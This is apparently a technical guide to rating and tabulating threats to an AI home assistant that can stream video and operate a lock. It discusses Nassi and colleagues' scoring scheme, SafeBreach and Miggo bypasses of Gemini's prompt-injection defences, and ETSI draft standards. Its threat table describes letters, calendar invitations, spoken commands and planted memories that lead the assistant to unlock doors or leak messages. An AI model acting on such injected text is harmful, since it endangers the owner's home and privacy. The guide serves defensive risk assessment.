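A team with twelve threats to consider before launch has to decide which to deal with first. Most schemes rate each threat's severity and likelihood, then combine the two ratings. Nassi and colleagues designed such a scheme for people who use AI assistants, adapting it from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars, and applied it to their own attacks on Gemini. Their scheme suits the example device because its scales cover attacks that open windows or stream live video, as well as those that steal money.

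### Impact: the worst of four factors

The team gives each threat a level on four factors. The worst of the four is the threat's impact.

| Level | Financial | Operational | Safety | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No loss | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Minor | Under $100 | Easy to undo | Slight effect on the user's mood, as from false information | Loss of harmless data, such as photos already on social media |
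| Moderate | Under $1,000 | Takes some effort to undo | Real distress, or a small physical change, such as a boiler switched on | Loss of the user's rough location |
| Severe | Under $10,000 | Takes a lot of effort to undo | A physical change that could lead to worse, such as an opened window | Loss of important data, such as calendar events |
| Critical | Over $10,000 | Loss of a capability, such as control of an account | Danger to life | Loss of emails or passwords, or live video or sound of the user |

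Opening a window costs the victim no money (negligible) and is easy to undo (minor), but a burglar could climb in (severe) and someone could photograph the resident at home (critical). The overall impact is critical because it takes the highest of the four levels. Averaging them would give moderate.

### Likelihood: the mean of six scores

For likelihood, the team scores six factors from 0 to 3. A higher score means an easier attack.

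| Factor | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Laptop or phone | One graphics processor (GPU), server or software-defined radio | Cluster of GPUs | Restricted tools, such as Pegasus spyware |
| Expertise | Layperson | Computing graduate | AI specialist with a doctorate | Several such specialists |
| Window of opportunity | Any time | Often | About once a month | About once a year |
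| Knowledge | Nothing, or public information | The user's email address | The user's password | How the assistant works inside |
| Preparation time | Under a day | Under a week | Under a month | Under a year |
| User interaction | None | A frequent request | An unusual request | Extensive, such as typing in personal details |

The likelihood is the mean of the six scores:

L = (equipment + expertise + window + knowledge + time + interaction) / 6

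A threat is rated "very unlikely" if its mean is below 0.6, "unlikely" from 0.6, "moderately likely" from 1.2, "likely" from 1.8 and "very likely" from 2.4.

For the calendar attacks, the attacker needs a laptop, a graduate's skills, the victim's email address and less than a day. The invitation can go out at any time, and the victim only has to ask about upcoming events:

L = (3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 15 / 6 = 2.5

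That makes the attacks very likely. The number measures how easy an attack is, which is different from how often it happens.

Averaging can also hide an obstacle that would stop almost every attacker. An attack that needs restricted spyware but is otherwise as easy as possible scores (0 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 3) / 6, which is also 2.5. Reviewers should therefore check for zeros before reading the mean.

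### The matrix

The team looks up the two results in a matrix to find the risk:

| Likelihood | Negligible | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Low | Medium | High | Very high | Critical |
| Likely | Low | Medium | High | High | Very high |
| Moderately likely | Very low | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely | Very low | Very low | Low | Medium | Medium |
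| Very unlikely | Very low | Very low | Very low | Low | Low |

The opened window has a critical impact and is very likely, so its risk is critical.

The paper's headline result is that 73 per cent of the threats it analysed carry a high to critical risk. Its text lists 14 threats: four critical, two very high, four high, three medium and one low. That puts ten of the 14, or 71 per cent, at high or above. The 73 per cent figure probably comes from the summary table, which has 15 rows because video streaming takes up two, and 11 of those rows are rated high or above. The paper also rates disinformation inconsistently. The text calls its impact minor, which would make it a medium risk under the matrix, but the table lists the impact as negligible and the risk as low.

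These slips barely affect the paper's argument, but the percentage means little. Every threat except phishing has the same likelihood score, so the percentage mostly reflects which outcomes the researchers chose to analyse. If they had added five more kinds of spam, the percentage would have fallen without Gemini becoming any safer.

### Scoring what remains after mitigations

The scheme rates residual risk by scoring the threat again as if the mitigations were in place. Nassi and colleagues considered five, including checks on what goes into and comes out of each agent, limits on chains of tool calls, and user confirmation. They assumed that an attacker would then need AI expertise, a cluster of GPUs, detailed knowledge of the defences and several months of preparation:

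L = (1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 = 7 / 6 = 1.17

This makes the attack unlikely, and the risk of the opened window falls from critical to medium. But 1.17 is just below the threshold of 1.2, and one more point on any factor would raise the score to 8 / 6 = 1.33, making the attack moderately likely and the risk high.

The six scores are also assumptions, because the paper reports no attempt to break the mitigated system. It gives all five classes of threat identical scores, although it matches misuse of an agent's own tools with only one mitigation and two other classes with all five mitigations.

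SafeBreach later used messages in ordinary language to get past the defences Google had deployed. Those defences were not identical to the five in the paper, but the bypass is the best available test of the assumption that an attacker would need months and special hardware. The rescoring below is this report's own calculation.

| Assumption about the attacker | Scores | Mean | Risk of the opened window |
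|---|---|---|---|
| As in the paper | 1, 1, 3, 0, 0, 2 | 1.17, unlikely | Medium |
| Needs only a laptop | 3, 1, 3, 0, 0, 2 | 1.50, moderately likely | High |
| Also needs only a graduate's skills and a way to message the victim | 3, 2, 3, 2, 0, 2 | 2.00, likely | Very high |
| Copies a bypass that someone else has found | 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2 | 2.50, very likely | Critical |

Some of these scores are debatable. SafeBreach doesn't say how long the work took, so the second and third rows keep the lowest score for time. The victim also has to answer a question after asking for notifications, which might justify a 1 for interaction. That would give the third row a mean of 1.83, which still counts as likely. The second row changes only the equipment score, and that alone raises the risk to high.

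The last row shows why a residual score goes out of date. The first attacker may spend months looking for a bypass, but until the maker blocks it, anyone who reads about it can repeat it in an afternoon. Google has since blocked this bypass, so the bottom two rows describe the period before the fix.

Other bypasses have followed the same pattern. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) reports that the security company Miggo found another way to extract meeting data, by putting carefully worded text in an invitation's description. That flaw is now fixed too. Gavish (2026), of Google's security team, writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on".

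A team should therefore base the residual score on the easiest attack path still open, ideally one that a tester has tried. Real attackers look for a way round a new defence, so a team that scores only a direct attack on it can easily underrate the risk. The team should also rescore the expertise and preparation time an attack requires as AI tools take over more of an attacker's work, even if the product stays the same.

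### Whether impact alone should set the priority

Microsoft argues that multiplying impact by likelihood doesn't work for systems that operate on a massive scale, because something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day. A high impact multiplied by a low likelihood then gives "false comfort". Suppose a maker has sold a million units, each handling 30 requests a day, and a fault occurs once in a million requests:

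1,000,000 × 30 / 1,000,000 = 30 faults a day

That is about 11,000 a year. The maker can be sure the fault will happen, even though any one owner could reasonably call it unlikely.

Microsoft therefore recommends using impact to decide which threats to address first, and likelihood to decide how to respond to each one. For rare but severe failures, the maker may rely on staff who can review a case and escalate it. Frequent failures need automatic controls. Every threat should have a response plan, however unlikely. In the matrix above, a very unlikely danger to life gets the same low risk rating as a very likely but harmless event, which is the kind of result that worries Microsoft.

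Rating both likelihood and impact helps a team with limited time decide which threats to address first, because impact alone may not rank them. On the example device, all four takeovers can give an attacker live video, and most of the other threats can expose recordings or private messages, so nearly all of them would be rated critical on impact alone. Likelihood separates a reused password, which an attacker can exploit in an evening, from a unit that someone has to alter in a factory. A team that ignored this difference might spend its budget on factory inspections without fixing the login page.

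The two approaches also measure different things. Microsoft's example is about how often a behaviour occurs across all interactions, which suits accidents such as false wake-ups (B4) or a faulty cache (B3). An attacker chooses the input and can try again, so the ease of the attack is more informative than its frequency among ordinary requests.

For a mass-market product, sorting threats by impact first, then by likelihood within each impact level, is safer. A low likelihood can then delay work on a critical threat, but it can't push that threat below a trivial one. The team should also record how many homes one attack can reach, because the scheme in the paper rates only the harm to a single user. Under that scheme, a server flaw that exposes thousands of cameras gets the same impact rating as one stolen password.

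### Why "medium" means different things

ETSI's draft standard combines impact with attack surface instead of scoring likelihood. Attack surface covers where the product is located, how others can communicate with it, which interfaces it has and who uses it. The standard sorts confidential data into three classes by the impact disclosure may have: inconvenience to the user for low-class data, a serious impact for medium-class data, and a significant or even irreversible impact for high-class data.

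The ratings differ most for the data that matters most on a device with a camera:

| Data | Class in ETSI's draft | Impact in the paper's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Private audio and video | Medium | Critical, if live |
| Calendar entries | Medium | Severe |
| Health data | High | No separate entry |

The ratings differ partly because the scales have different purposes. ETSI assigns one class to each type of data, and that class helps determine which requirements a product must meet. "Private video" covers both a picture of a cereal box and a picture of someone undressing. Nassi and colleagues rate the outcome of a particular attack, so they can rate live recording as worse than stealing a calendar. Even so, medium is a low class for video from a camera in someone's home.

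A sensing function such as the camera takes its class from the data it captures, so it is normally medium too. According to the draft's headings, its two requirements on privileged access apply only to high-class data and functions, so neither would cover a camera or recordings classed as medium.

A reviewer could reasonably ask for a higher rating, because the draft defines health data as anything that indicates a person's health condition and notes that data in a real product can belong to several types. A kitchen camera will eventually record a pill box or a walking frame. The cautious choice is to treat stored recordings as health data, which puts them in the high class.

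The team shouldn't use the data class it chooses as its own impact rating, because a product can meet every requirement for medium-class data and still expose someone to critical harm.

The draft's own threat table lists 19 threat scenarios and marks every one as reduced to an acceptable residual risk. It names the mitigations for each scenario but gives no likelihood before or after mitigation. These ratings are general judgements about products that follow the standard, so the maker still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable for this particular assistant with this lock.

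### What CVSS and OWASP add

CVSS, the security industry's standard scale, rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. It helps with A2, because a maker can look up the published score for a flaw in a component it bought. OWASP's scoring system for AI agents, AIVSS, starts with a flaw's technical severity and raises it according to ten features of the agent, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. These features include acting without human verification, the reach of the agent's tools and the use of sensors. This helps show that the same flaw is more serious in an assistant that can open a door. Neither scale can rate the threat from a former partner who opens the app, because there is no flaw to score.

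### Rating A1, B1 and C1 on the example device

These ratings use the scheme from the paper and assume that the maker has not yet added any mitigations.

| Factor | A1 | B1 | C1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3: a laptop | 3: a phone | 3: a printer and a stamp |
| Expertise | 2: can run a program that tries passwords | 3: can open an app | 2: can write and test the wording |
| Window of opportunity | 3: any time | 3: any time | 3: can post a letter on any day |
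| Knowledge | 1: the password | 1: the password | 2: the postal address |
| Preparation time | 3: under a day | 3: under a day | 2: a few days of practice on another unit |
| User interaction | 3: none | 3: none | 1: the owner has to show the letter to the camera |
| Mean | 15 / 6 = 2.50 | 16 / 6 = 2.67 | 13 / 6 = 2.17 |
| Likelihood | Very likely | Very likely | Likely |
| Impact | Critical: live video | Critical: live video | Critical: private messages sent to a stranger |
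| Risk | Critical | Critical | Very high |

#### A1

The knowledge score for A1 is debatable. The scheme gives 1 when an attacker needs the password, but 3 when the information is already on the internet, and a leaked password fits both descriptions. A score of 3 would raise the mean to 2.83, which is still in the same band.

Suppose the maker then requires a six-digit code at login. The easiest remaining path may be a fake login page that collects both the password and the code. Nassi and colleagues score phishing the same as their other attacks except on the amount of interaction, which gives (3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 0) / 6 = 2.17. The attack is still likely, so the risk falls by only one step, to very high. Passkeys would block this path too, and the team would then score the next easiest, such as malware on the owner's phone or a call to the maker's support staff.

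#### C1

C1's likelihood score is the least certain, because the published tests of text placed in front of a camera didn't involve using a letter to operate a lock. If the attack needed an AI specialist and several weeks, the mean would be (3 + 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 1) / 6 = 1.83, which is still just inside "likely".

Two possible mitigations for C1 show what the matrix can hide:

- The tool service asks the owner to confirm on the phone before it unlocks the door or sends a message. The letter now has to persuade the owner as well as the model, so the mean might fall to (3 + 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0) / 6 = 1.67, or moderately likely. The impact is still critical, and the matrix gives a high risk.
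- The tool service withdraws the unlock, send and save tools whenever a picture is in the prompt. The likelihood stays at 2.17, but now the letter can only affect what the assistant says. If the worst result is offensive speech, which the paper rates as moderate, the matrix again gives a high risk.

A successful attack could still open the front door in the first design, while in the second it could make the assistant insult someone. A team that recorded only "high" for both would see no difference between them, but a team that sorted by impact would prefer the second.

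#### B1

The scheme fits B1 badly. Only a handful of people can carry out B1 in a given home, so its frequency depends on what those people want, which none of the six factors covers. A couple who happily share the app therefore get the same 2.67 as a couple who separated last week. For A1, by contrast, ease is a reasonable guide to frequency, because anyone on the internet can try a leaked password and some people will.

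The most useful mitigations for B1 also leave the score unchanged. A chime when the live view opens, or a spoken list of who can watch, makes it harder to keep watching secretly, but the scheme has no factor for detection. Removing the former partner's access changes the rating, because that person would then have to steal a password, which is A1.

The impact rating also depends on who counts as the victim. The paper defines the user as the person who uses the assistant. If an employer uses the device to watch a cleaner, the employer is the user and suffers no harm, so read literally, that definition would make the impact negligible. The team has to rate the harm to the person recorded, whether or not that person has an account.

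For B1, the team should keep the critical impact rating and replace the mean with facts a reviewer can check, such as how many people can open the live view and how long one of them could watch before anyone in the room found out. Nobody has measured how common this kind of viewing is, so the team has to prioritise B1 by its impact.

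## Building the summary table of threats and mitigations

A summary table lists each attack beside its severity rating, the maker's mitigation and the evidence that the mitigation worked. A reviewer needs all of these to make use of a rating such as "critical". Table B.1 in EN 304 631, ETSI's July 2026 draft standard for home assistants, is a published example that a team can start from, adding columns for what it leaves out.

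### How ETSI's table works

The first four columns of each row can be read as a sentence. The remaining columns list the clauses that reduce the threat, the product features that affect which protection is needed, and a verdict. In the first row they contain the following:

| Column | Meaning | Row 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat actor | Who or what causes the harm | A threat actor |
| Threat action | What the actor does | Uses or misuses |
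| Asset | What the action affects | A function whose use can cause harm |
| Threat details | Where it happens and in what circumstances | On the assistant |
| Requirements for mitigation | Clauses of the draft, in three groups | 10 for prevention, 12 for information, 1 for restoration |
| Attack surface | Features that make a difference to the mitigation | Communication types, interfaces and physical surroundings |
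| Risk coverage | C if the remaining risk is acceptable, N if it is not | C |

Unlocking the door is one such function on the example device. The prevention group includes access control, authentication, permissions no wider than necessary and a way to revoke them. The information group consists mostly of logs, plus a warning when a security function is unavailable. Restoration means a factory reset, which removes an intruder's settings but can't undo any harm done while the door was open.

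The three groups are worth copying because they show which threats have uneven protection. The row on reading data after its deletion lists only preventive measures, so nobody would find out if the deletion had failed. The row on power cuts lists no preventive measures, which is reasonable because an assistant can't stop a power cut.

A reviewer still has to read the clauses behind each group. For products in the highest risk class, the draft requires the log to keep each entry for 28 days, or until 1,000 newer entries exist, or until the user has received notice of the deletion. Any one of these is enough. If 30 requests a day create three entries each, the second condition is met after about 11 days:

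1,000 / (30 × 3) ≈ 11

A false memory (C4) that takes effect after two weeks could therefore outlast the record of how it was introduced. The draft also requires devices to let users easily switch logging off, which would help a former partner or an employer who wants to watch someone unnoticed (B1).

### What the 19 rows leave out

The numbering runs to 20 but skips 11, and all 19 rows have the verdict C. Three of those verdicts are doubtful for a device with a microphone. They concern tampering with data in working memory, reading it during use and reading it after use. The only mitigation in each row is the clause on privileged access, which doesn't cover medium-class data such as private audio. These rows therefore list no requirement that applies to the two seconds of sound in the example device's buffer.

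The larger gap is prompt injection, which no row names. This is odd in a standard for products that, by definition, act on natural-language prompts. Its definitions even recognise that the input that triggers a function can come from people, other services or the physical surroundings. Three rows come close:

- Row 1 covers the misuse of a harmful function. But access control and authentication don't stop a misled assistant, because it acts for the owner's account.
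- Row 17 covers an attacker who exploits an "implementation vulnerability". Prompt injection needs no programming mistake.
- Row 18 covers a user who unknowingly does the wrong thing, which describes the misunderstood "yes" in SafeBreach's attack on Gemini. Its only mitigation is a clear layout for security settings on a screen, and that attack involved no settings screen.

The team can write the missing row in ETSI's format: a threat actor places instructions in content that the assistant processes for a user, and the assistant uses a harmful function as a result. The row would list withdrawing tools and asking for confirmation under prevention, a log of where each piece of the prompt came from under information, and deleting planted memories under restoration. The verdict should be N until someone has tested the product.

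### Whether the input rules reach prompt injection

Only row 17 cites clauses 5.12.1 and 5.12.2, on validating and sanitising outside input. Clause 5.12.1 requires validation of input that arrives by public, adjacent or local communication. It omits "strict local" communication, which requires someone to be physically present at the product, as with a keypad. A letter the owner holds up to the lens arguably counts as strict local input. The validation rule would then not apply to C1, even if the letter's author lives in another country.

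An invitation (C3) arrives over the internet, so the rule applies. But according to a note to the clause, a check for a broad purpose will be less specific than one for a narrow purpose, so a maker could probably comply by confirming that the invitation's title is text of a reasonable length.

Clause 5.12.2 comes closer: where validation can't prevent an incident, the product must scan the input for a pattern suited to the function and remove or alter the dangerous parts. The clause has no exception for strict local communication, and it could cover a hostile letter or invitation. But a persuasive sentence can take any form, so it is harder to detect than the database commands stripped in the draft's example, which have a recognisable form.

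The test for the clause covers less than the clause's wording does. Under clause 6.12.2, the tester sends input with "common code injection patterns" and observes what the product does. An assistant that removed database commands but obeyed a polite request in a calendar title could pass. The clause doesn't rule out adding hostile sentences to the test inputs, so a reviewer can ask the maker to include them. Passing would still be weak evidence that the product resists prompt injection, because attackers who adapted their wording beat most of the filters Nasr and colleagues tested.

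### Other versions and sister drafts

The July text replaced an April draft in which ETSI told readers to expect substantial changes before publication. A German project to adopt ETSI's standard began on 19 August 2026 and still refers to the July version. Anyone who copies the table should record which version they used.

ETSI's *Cybersecurity requirements for internet connected toys* (2026) has the same 19 rows, again all marked C and without prompt injection, but adds parental controls to row 1. It leaves out protections that matter a great deal for a talking toy. For confidential data that a product processes unnecessarily, the assistant draft lists seven requirements, including a recording signal and a mute control. The toy draft lists only a general duty to minimise data, so a toy like Eiliko could meet the draft with no recording light or mute switch. The toy draft also doesn't give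 users a right to see log entries that affect their privacy.

ETSI's draft *Cybersecurity requirements for personal wearable* (2026) has clauses on validating and sanitising input under the same headings as the assistant draft. It covers a recording signal but has no clause on muting. It describes two groups of products, those for monitoring health and those for children, so camera glasses for adults may fall outside it unless they also track health. A public enquiry on the wearable draft in Lithuania ran until 11 October 2026, and comments from such enquiries could still change the text.

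The fourth draft, EN 304 632, covers smart door locks, security cameras, baby monitors and alarm systems, according to *Cybersecurity requirements for smart home products with security functionalities* (2026), a project notice from DIN, the German standards body. It therefore covers the lock that the example device operates. The lock's maker may have its own threat table, and the assistant's team should ask for it, because a command that crosses T5 is an output in the assistant's table and an input in the lock maker's.

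### Columns for the example device

The table for the example device has twelve columns, each of which prevents a particular mistake.

| Column | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Number | Two people use the same name for different threats |
| Category | A server flaw goes to the people who tune the model |
| Attack path | Nobody can tell what to test |
| Precondition | The mitigation leaves the cause in place |
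| Asset and harm | A search for ways to watch the household misses an injection that streams video |
| Rating before | Nobody sees how much depends on the mitigation |
| Mitigation | A plan passes for a finished safeguard |
| Evidence | A safeguard that exists only on paper lowers the rating |
| Rating after | Readers take "fixed" to mean that no risk remains |
| Owner | Everyone assumes that somebody else accepted the risk |
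| Last test | An old result passes for a current one |
| Linked rows | The team repairs a server and leaves a false memory behind |

A mitigation cell should describe only what the product does today, and planned work belongs in the team's task list. *Group Risks*, an example table on the website of the Spanish standards body UNE, mixes existing measures with other kinds of entry. One cell lists a secure storage library that the app already uses. Another contains a recommendation for regular backups and a recovery test, which leaves the reader unsure whether any backups exist. A third reads "Not applied because of low risk", without identifying who judged the risk.

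For the evidence column, the team can follow the structure of ETSI's tests, which set the pass conditions in advance and require records that let someone else verify the result. The number of attempts also matters, because an attack that has failed 50 times out of 50 could still have a true success rate of about 6 per cent, using the same 95 per cent standard as for false wake-ups.

ETSI's verdict column allows only C or N. An early template for ETSI's browser standard also had headings for risks that the requirements don't treat, whether a remaining risk is tolerable, and what to do about it. In the example table, the "after" column names the easiest attack path still open, so the owner knows what they are being asked to accept.

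### The completed table

The device is fictional, and so are the job titles, dates and test results below. A real table should give the owner's name instead of a job title. Ratings show impact first, then likelihood. B1 to B4 list facts about exposure instead of a likelihood score, because that score doesn't suit insiders or accidents. The table is split into two halves, with entries matched by number.

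| No. | Category | Attack path | Precondition | Asset and harm | Before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Takeover | An attacker logs in at P4 with a leaked password and opens the live view | The owner reused the password | Live video: a stranger watches the home | Critical, very likely |
| A2 | Takeover | An attacker in a parked car runs code on P2 through its Bluetooth set-up | The set-up service is on and has a flaw | Camera and lock: a stranger watches or enters | Critical, likely |
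| A3 | Takeover | A customer uses one unit's key to command other people's units through P4 | P4 checks no ownership records | Cameras and locks in many homes | Critical, likely |
| A4 | Takeover | A reseller adds a program to P2, which runs in the buyer's home | P2 starts software that the maker did not sign | Camera and home network: a stranger watches | Critical, moderately likely |
| B1 | Sensor access | A former partner who is still logged in opens the live view | Nobody removed that phone | Live video and clips: control over someone's life | Critical; unnoticed for months |
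| B2 | Sensor access | A support worker opens a clip in P5 out of curiosity | Staff accounts can open any clip | Recordings: staff see private moments | Critical; 40 people have access |
| B3 | Sensor access | After an outage, P4 sends clips to the wrong customer | P4 relies on a cache to match clips to accounts | Recordings: strangers see the home | Critical; thousands of homes at once |
| B4 | Sensor access | P2 mistakes television speech for the wake word and uploads what follows | The microphones are on | Private conversation reaches the maker | Severe; up to once a day |
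| C1 | Prompt injection | A letter held up to the lens makes P7 send messages to a stranger | P7 can send while a picture is in the prompt | Private messages: a stranger reads them | Critical, likely |
| C2 | Prompt injection | Someone at the window says the wake word and orders the door open | Any voice may use the lock | Lock: a stranger enters | Critical, very likely |
| C3 | Prompt injection | An invitation's title makes P7 unlock the door when the owner asks about the day | P7 can unlock after reading outside text | Lock: a stranger enters | Critical, very likely |
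| C4 | Prompt injection | A message plants a false memory in P8, and P7 acts on it days later | P7 can save text from messages | Memory: later requests go wrong, up to an open door | Critical, likely |

| No. | Mitigation | Evidence | After, with what remains | Owner | Last test (2026) | Linked rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | P4 requires a six-digit code | Login without the app or the code: refused | Critical, likely: fake login page | Head of accounts | 3 November | None |
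| A2 | Bluetooth stays off until someone presses a button; no open ports | Radio and port scans: no reply | Critical, moderately likely: flaw in the Wi-Fi software | Head of device software | 10 November | A3 |
| A3 | P4 checks ownership on every request | Two-account test on every server: all attempts refused | Critical, moderately likely: intruder on the servers | Head of cloud services | 17 November | B3, C4 |
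| A4 | Secure boot | Restart with an altered system file: not run | Critical, moderately likely: unchanged | Head of manufacturing | None | A3 |
| B1 | A chime sounds when the live view opens; the unit names all viewers on request | Live view opened from a second phone: chime heard | Critical; replaying old clips is still silent | Head of privacy | 5 November | A1 |
| B2 | Support staff see only clips that owners submit | Test worker tried 20 other clips: all refused | Critical; four engineers can still open P5 | Head of support | 12 November | None |
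| B3 | P4 checks the main ownership records before sending; clips last 30 days | 5,000 simulated units reconnected: no wrong clips | Critical; up to 900 clips per home | Head of cloud services | 18 November | A2, C3 |
| B4 | Higher wake-word threshold | 90 units for a day each: no false wake-ups | Severe; less than once a month | Head of speech | 24 November | B2, B3 |
| C1 | P9 withdraws the unlock, send and save tools while a picture is in the prompt | Three testers, five days: no withdrawn tool ran | Moderate, likely: offensive speech | Head of assistant | 20 November | C4 |
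| C2 | The owner's phone confirms unlocking, sending and saving | Loudspeaker at the window, 50 attempts: door stayed locked | Critical, very likely: messages read aloud | Head of assistant | 20 November | C4 |
| C3 | P9 withdraws the same tools after outside text arrives | Three testers, five days: no withdrawn tool ran | Moderate, very likely: offensive speech | Head of assistant | 20 November | A1, C4 |
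| C4 | As C3, and memory accepts only fixed fields | Check after seven days: not finished | Critical, likely: unchanged | Head of assistant | None | None |

The team lowers a rating only after the mitigation passes its test. A4 and C4 therefore keep their original ratings, although both mitigations are in place and may well work. Without this rule, a team under pressure to launch could lower ratings throughout the table just by describing better safeguards.

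C2 passed its test, but its rating did not change because the mitigation covers only part of the threat. Confirmation on the phone keeps the door locked, but someone at the window can still ask the assistant to read out the owner's messages and hear them. The team might have missed this if it had recorded only that the door stayed shut. The person responsible for the row can now require confirmation before the assistant reads messages aloud, or remove that function.

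B2 has a similar residual risk. A cell listing only "staff access restricted" would leave out the four engineers who still have access, the same gap that Ring left in 2017.

### Repairing a badly written row

Many first drafts contain a row like this one:

| Threat | Rating | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | High | Use encryption |

A reviewer can't disagree with it because it makes no checkable claim. The team can fix it one column at a time.

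1. **Attack path.** The reviewer asks the row's author which attack they had in mind. It might be a leaked password or a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up, and each of those needs its own row. Suppose the author was thinking of the DJI Romo. The path becomes "A customer uses one unit's key to command other people's units through P4."
2. **Precondition.** The attack works only if P4 checks no ownership records. Encryption is therefore the wrong mitigation, and DJI's robots already had it.
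3. **Asset and harm.** "Hacking" gives no idea of what is at stake. The new entry is "Cameras and locks in many homes."
4. **Rating before.** "High" could refer to the harm, the likelihood or a combination. The team scores both and writes "Critical, likely."
5. **Mitigation.** An ownership check on every request replaces encryption. Encryption still protects the traffic on F2 from eavesdroppers, so the team keeps it in a list of standard protections.
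6. **Evidence.** The team registers two units to separate accounts and tries to control one with the other's key, on every server. The rating stays the same until all attempts fail.
7. **The remaining columns.** The team names the easiest path left, the owner and the test date. It also links the row to B3 and C4, because an intruder on the server could copy recordings and plant memories.

The result is row A3. The second step matters most because it shows that the original mitigation would not have fixed the flaw. A team short of time should at least write the path and the precondition for every row.

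### One row per path or per outcome

A table with one row per outcome is short and easy to explain to managers. But a stranger can open the example device's door by eight routes, so the row for that outcome would have to list several mitigations and owners under a single rating. Closing one route might not visibly change the table.

One row per path would instead make the table too long. A1 alone has at least four paths: a reused password, a fake login page, malware on the phone and a call to the support desk. If every threat had four, the twelve rows would become 48.

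Each row of the example table covers one threat and shows the easiest path to it. When the team closes that path, the next easiest replaces it, as the fake login page would in A1. A threat needs a second row when two of its paths have different owners or when a single test can't cover both. The reader can find every way of reaching one outcome by searching the harm column. In a longer table, the team can also group related rows under shared headings, as UNE does with credential theft, while each row keeps its own number.

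### How many rows a reviewer can handle

The practical limit depends on how long a row takes to check. Suppose a reviewer needs ten minutes to read one, open the test record and compare the two. Twelve rows would take two hours, which fits into a morning. The 48 rows above would take eight hours, and a table with a row for each of the 93 STRIDE questions would take more than 15. Few people would check the last rows of such a table as carefully as the first.

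Reviewers also spend this time on wrong entries. At ten minutes each, the 63 incorrect threats from one team in Mbaka and Tuma's experiment would take a reviewer over ten hours.

A table with few rows can look simpler than it is if its cells only refer to other text. ETSI's 19 rows contain 79 references to clauses, and a reader has to look up each clause to learn the mitigation. Each mitigation cell in a summary table should briefly describe the mitigation, even if it also gives a reference.

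### What belongs in an annex

The annex holds what a reviewer needs to check a row but not to understand it. This includes the full attack paths with their flows, the test records, the answers to the 93 questions, the list of standard protections and the scores behind the ratings. The scores for the example device cover the six likelihood factors in this order: equipment, expertise, window of opportunity, knowledge, preparation time and user interaction.

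| No. | Scores before | Mean | Scores after | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 3, 2, 3, 1, 3, 3 | 2.50 | 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 0 | 2.17 |
| A2 | 3, 2, 2, 0, 1, 3 | 1.83 | 3, 1, 2, 0, 0, 3 | 1.50 |
| A3 | 3, 2, 3, 0, 2, 3 | 2.17 | 3, 1, 3, 0, 0, 3 | 1.67 |
| A4 | 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 3 | 1.67 | Unchanged | 1.67 |
| C1 | 3, 2, 3, 2, 2, 1 | 2.17 | Unchanged | 2.17 |
| C2 | 3, 3, 2, 3, 3, 3 | 2.83 | Unchanged | 2.83 |
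| C3 | 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2 | 2.50 | Unchanged | 2.50 |
| C4 | 3, 2, 3, 2, 2, 2 | 2.33 | Unchanged | 2.33 |

Readers can tell from the likelihood scores which ratings are fragile. A2 is only just "likely" before mitigation, and one point less on any factor would make it "moderately likely". Mitigation doesn't change the scores for C1 and C3 because it lowers only the impact, so both ratings depend on P9 reliably withdrawing the tools. If a later update gives the assistant a new tool and P9 doesn't withdraw it, both ratings could return to critical.

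A maker that also follows ETSI's draft can add a cross-reference to the annex. A1 corresponds to row 1 of ETSI's table, A2 to row 17, A4 to row 12 and B4 to row 5. C1 to C4 have no corresponding row, so their entry should be "none". Filing them under row 17 would give them that row's verdict of C, based on a test that may never include a hostile sentence.

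## Reviewing the table and keeping it current

The person who approves the table usually did not write it, and may know less about radio protocols or language models than the people who did. The approver's job is to check that the diagram, paths, mitigations, tests and names fit together, and does not include finding new attacks. The checks should follow that order because a test record is useless if it covers a path that does not exist on the device.

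### The checks, in order

The approver starts by checking the diagram's eleven parts and six trust boundaries. Each needs a row or a stated reason for having none. In the example table, no row begins with a break at T4 or T5. For T5, the boundary with other companies' products, the annex can explain that attacks on the lock's own radio belong in the lock maker's table, which the team has read. The missing row for T4 is harder to justify. Injected text has already crossed T3 before it reaches T4, so C1 to C4 cover it, but a model can also call the unlock tool by mistake, with no attacker involved. The team set such faults aside when it made its list, so the approver should ask where it recorded them.

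The tool service (P9) appears only in the mitigation column. The mitigations in all four injection rows rely on it to withdraw tools or ask the owner for confirmation, so one bug in P9 could reopen all four threats at once. The team should run P9's tests before every release, but the table doesn't need a thirteenth threat for this.

Next, the approver follows each path across the diagram. Every step should name a part or a flow, and each flow should start where the previous step ended. Row B2 fails this check. A support worker opens a clip in the recordings store (P5), but the diagram has no flow from P5 to staff. The path is plausible, so the diagram must be missing the console that support staff use. Bondu's toy exposed children's conversations through a console of that kind. The team has to add the console to the diagram and answer the STRIDE questions for it.

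The approver then finds the step on which each mitigation acts. Secure boot (A4) acts when the altered program tries to start. The chime in B1 alerts the people in the room but doesn't stop the former partner from seeing it. The alert helps only if they can respond, for example by closing the lens cover. The team should delete any entry that acts on no step, such as "staff training" beside a hostile invitation.

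Every claim also needs a test. ETSI pairs each technical requirement in clause 5 of its draft with assessment criteria under the same label in clause 6. A team can also give each row and its test the same label, which makes a missing test easy to spot. The example table is missing two tests, for A4 and C4.

Finally, every residual risk needs a named owner who had the power to refuse it. The approver can ask whether the product would have shipped even if that person had said no, in which case their signature means little.

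The owner also needs criteria for judging which risks are acceptable. The Slovenski inštitut za standardizacijo's *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* (2025), the Slovenian edition of a draft European standard, has the maker set these criteria before assessing the risks. A team that sets them afterwards can choose criteria its product already meets.

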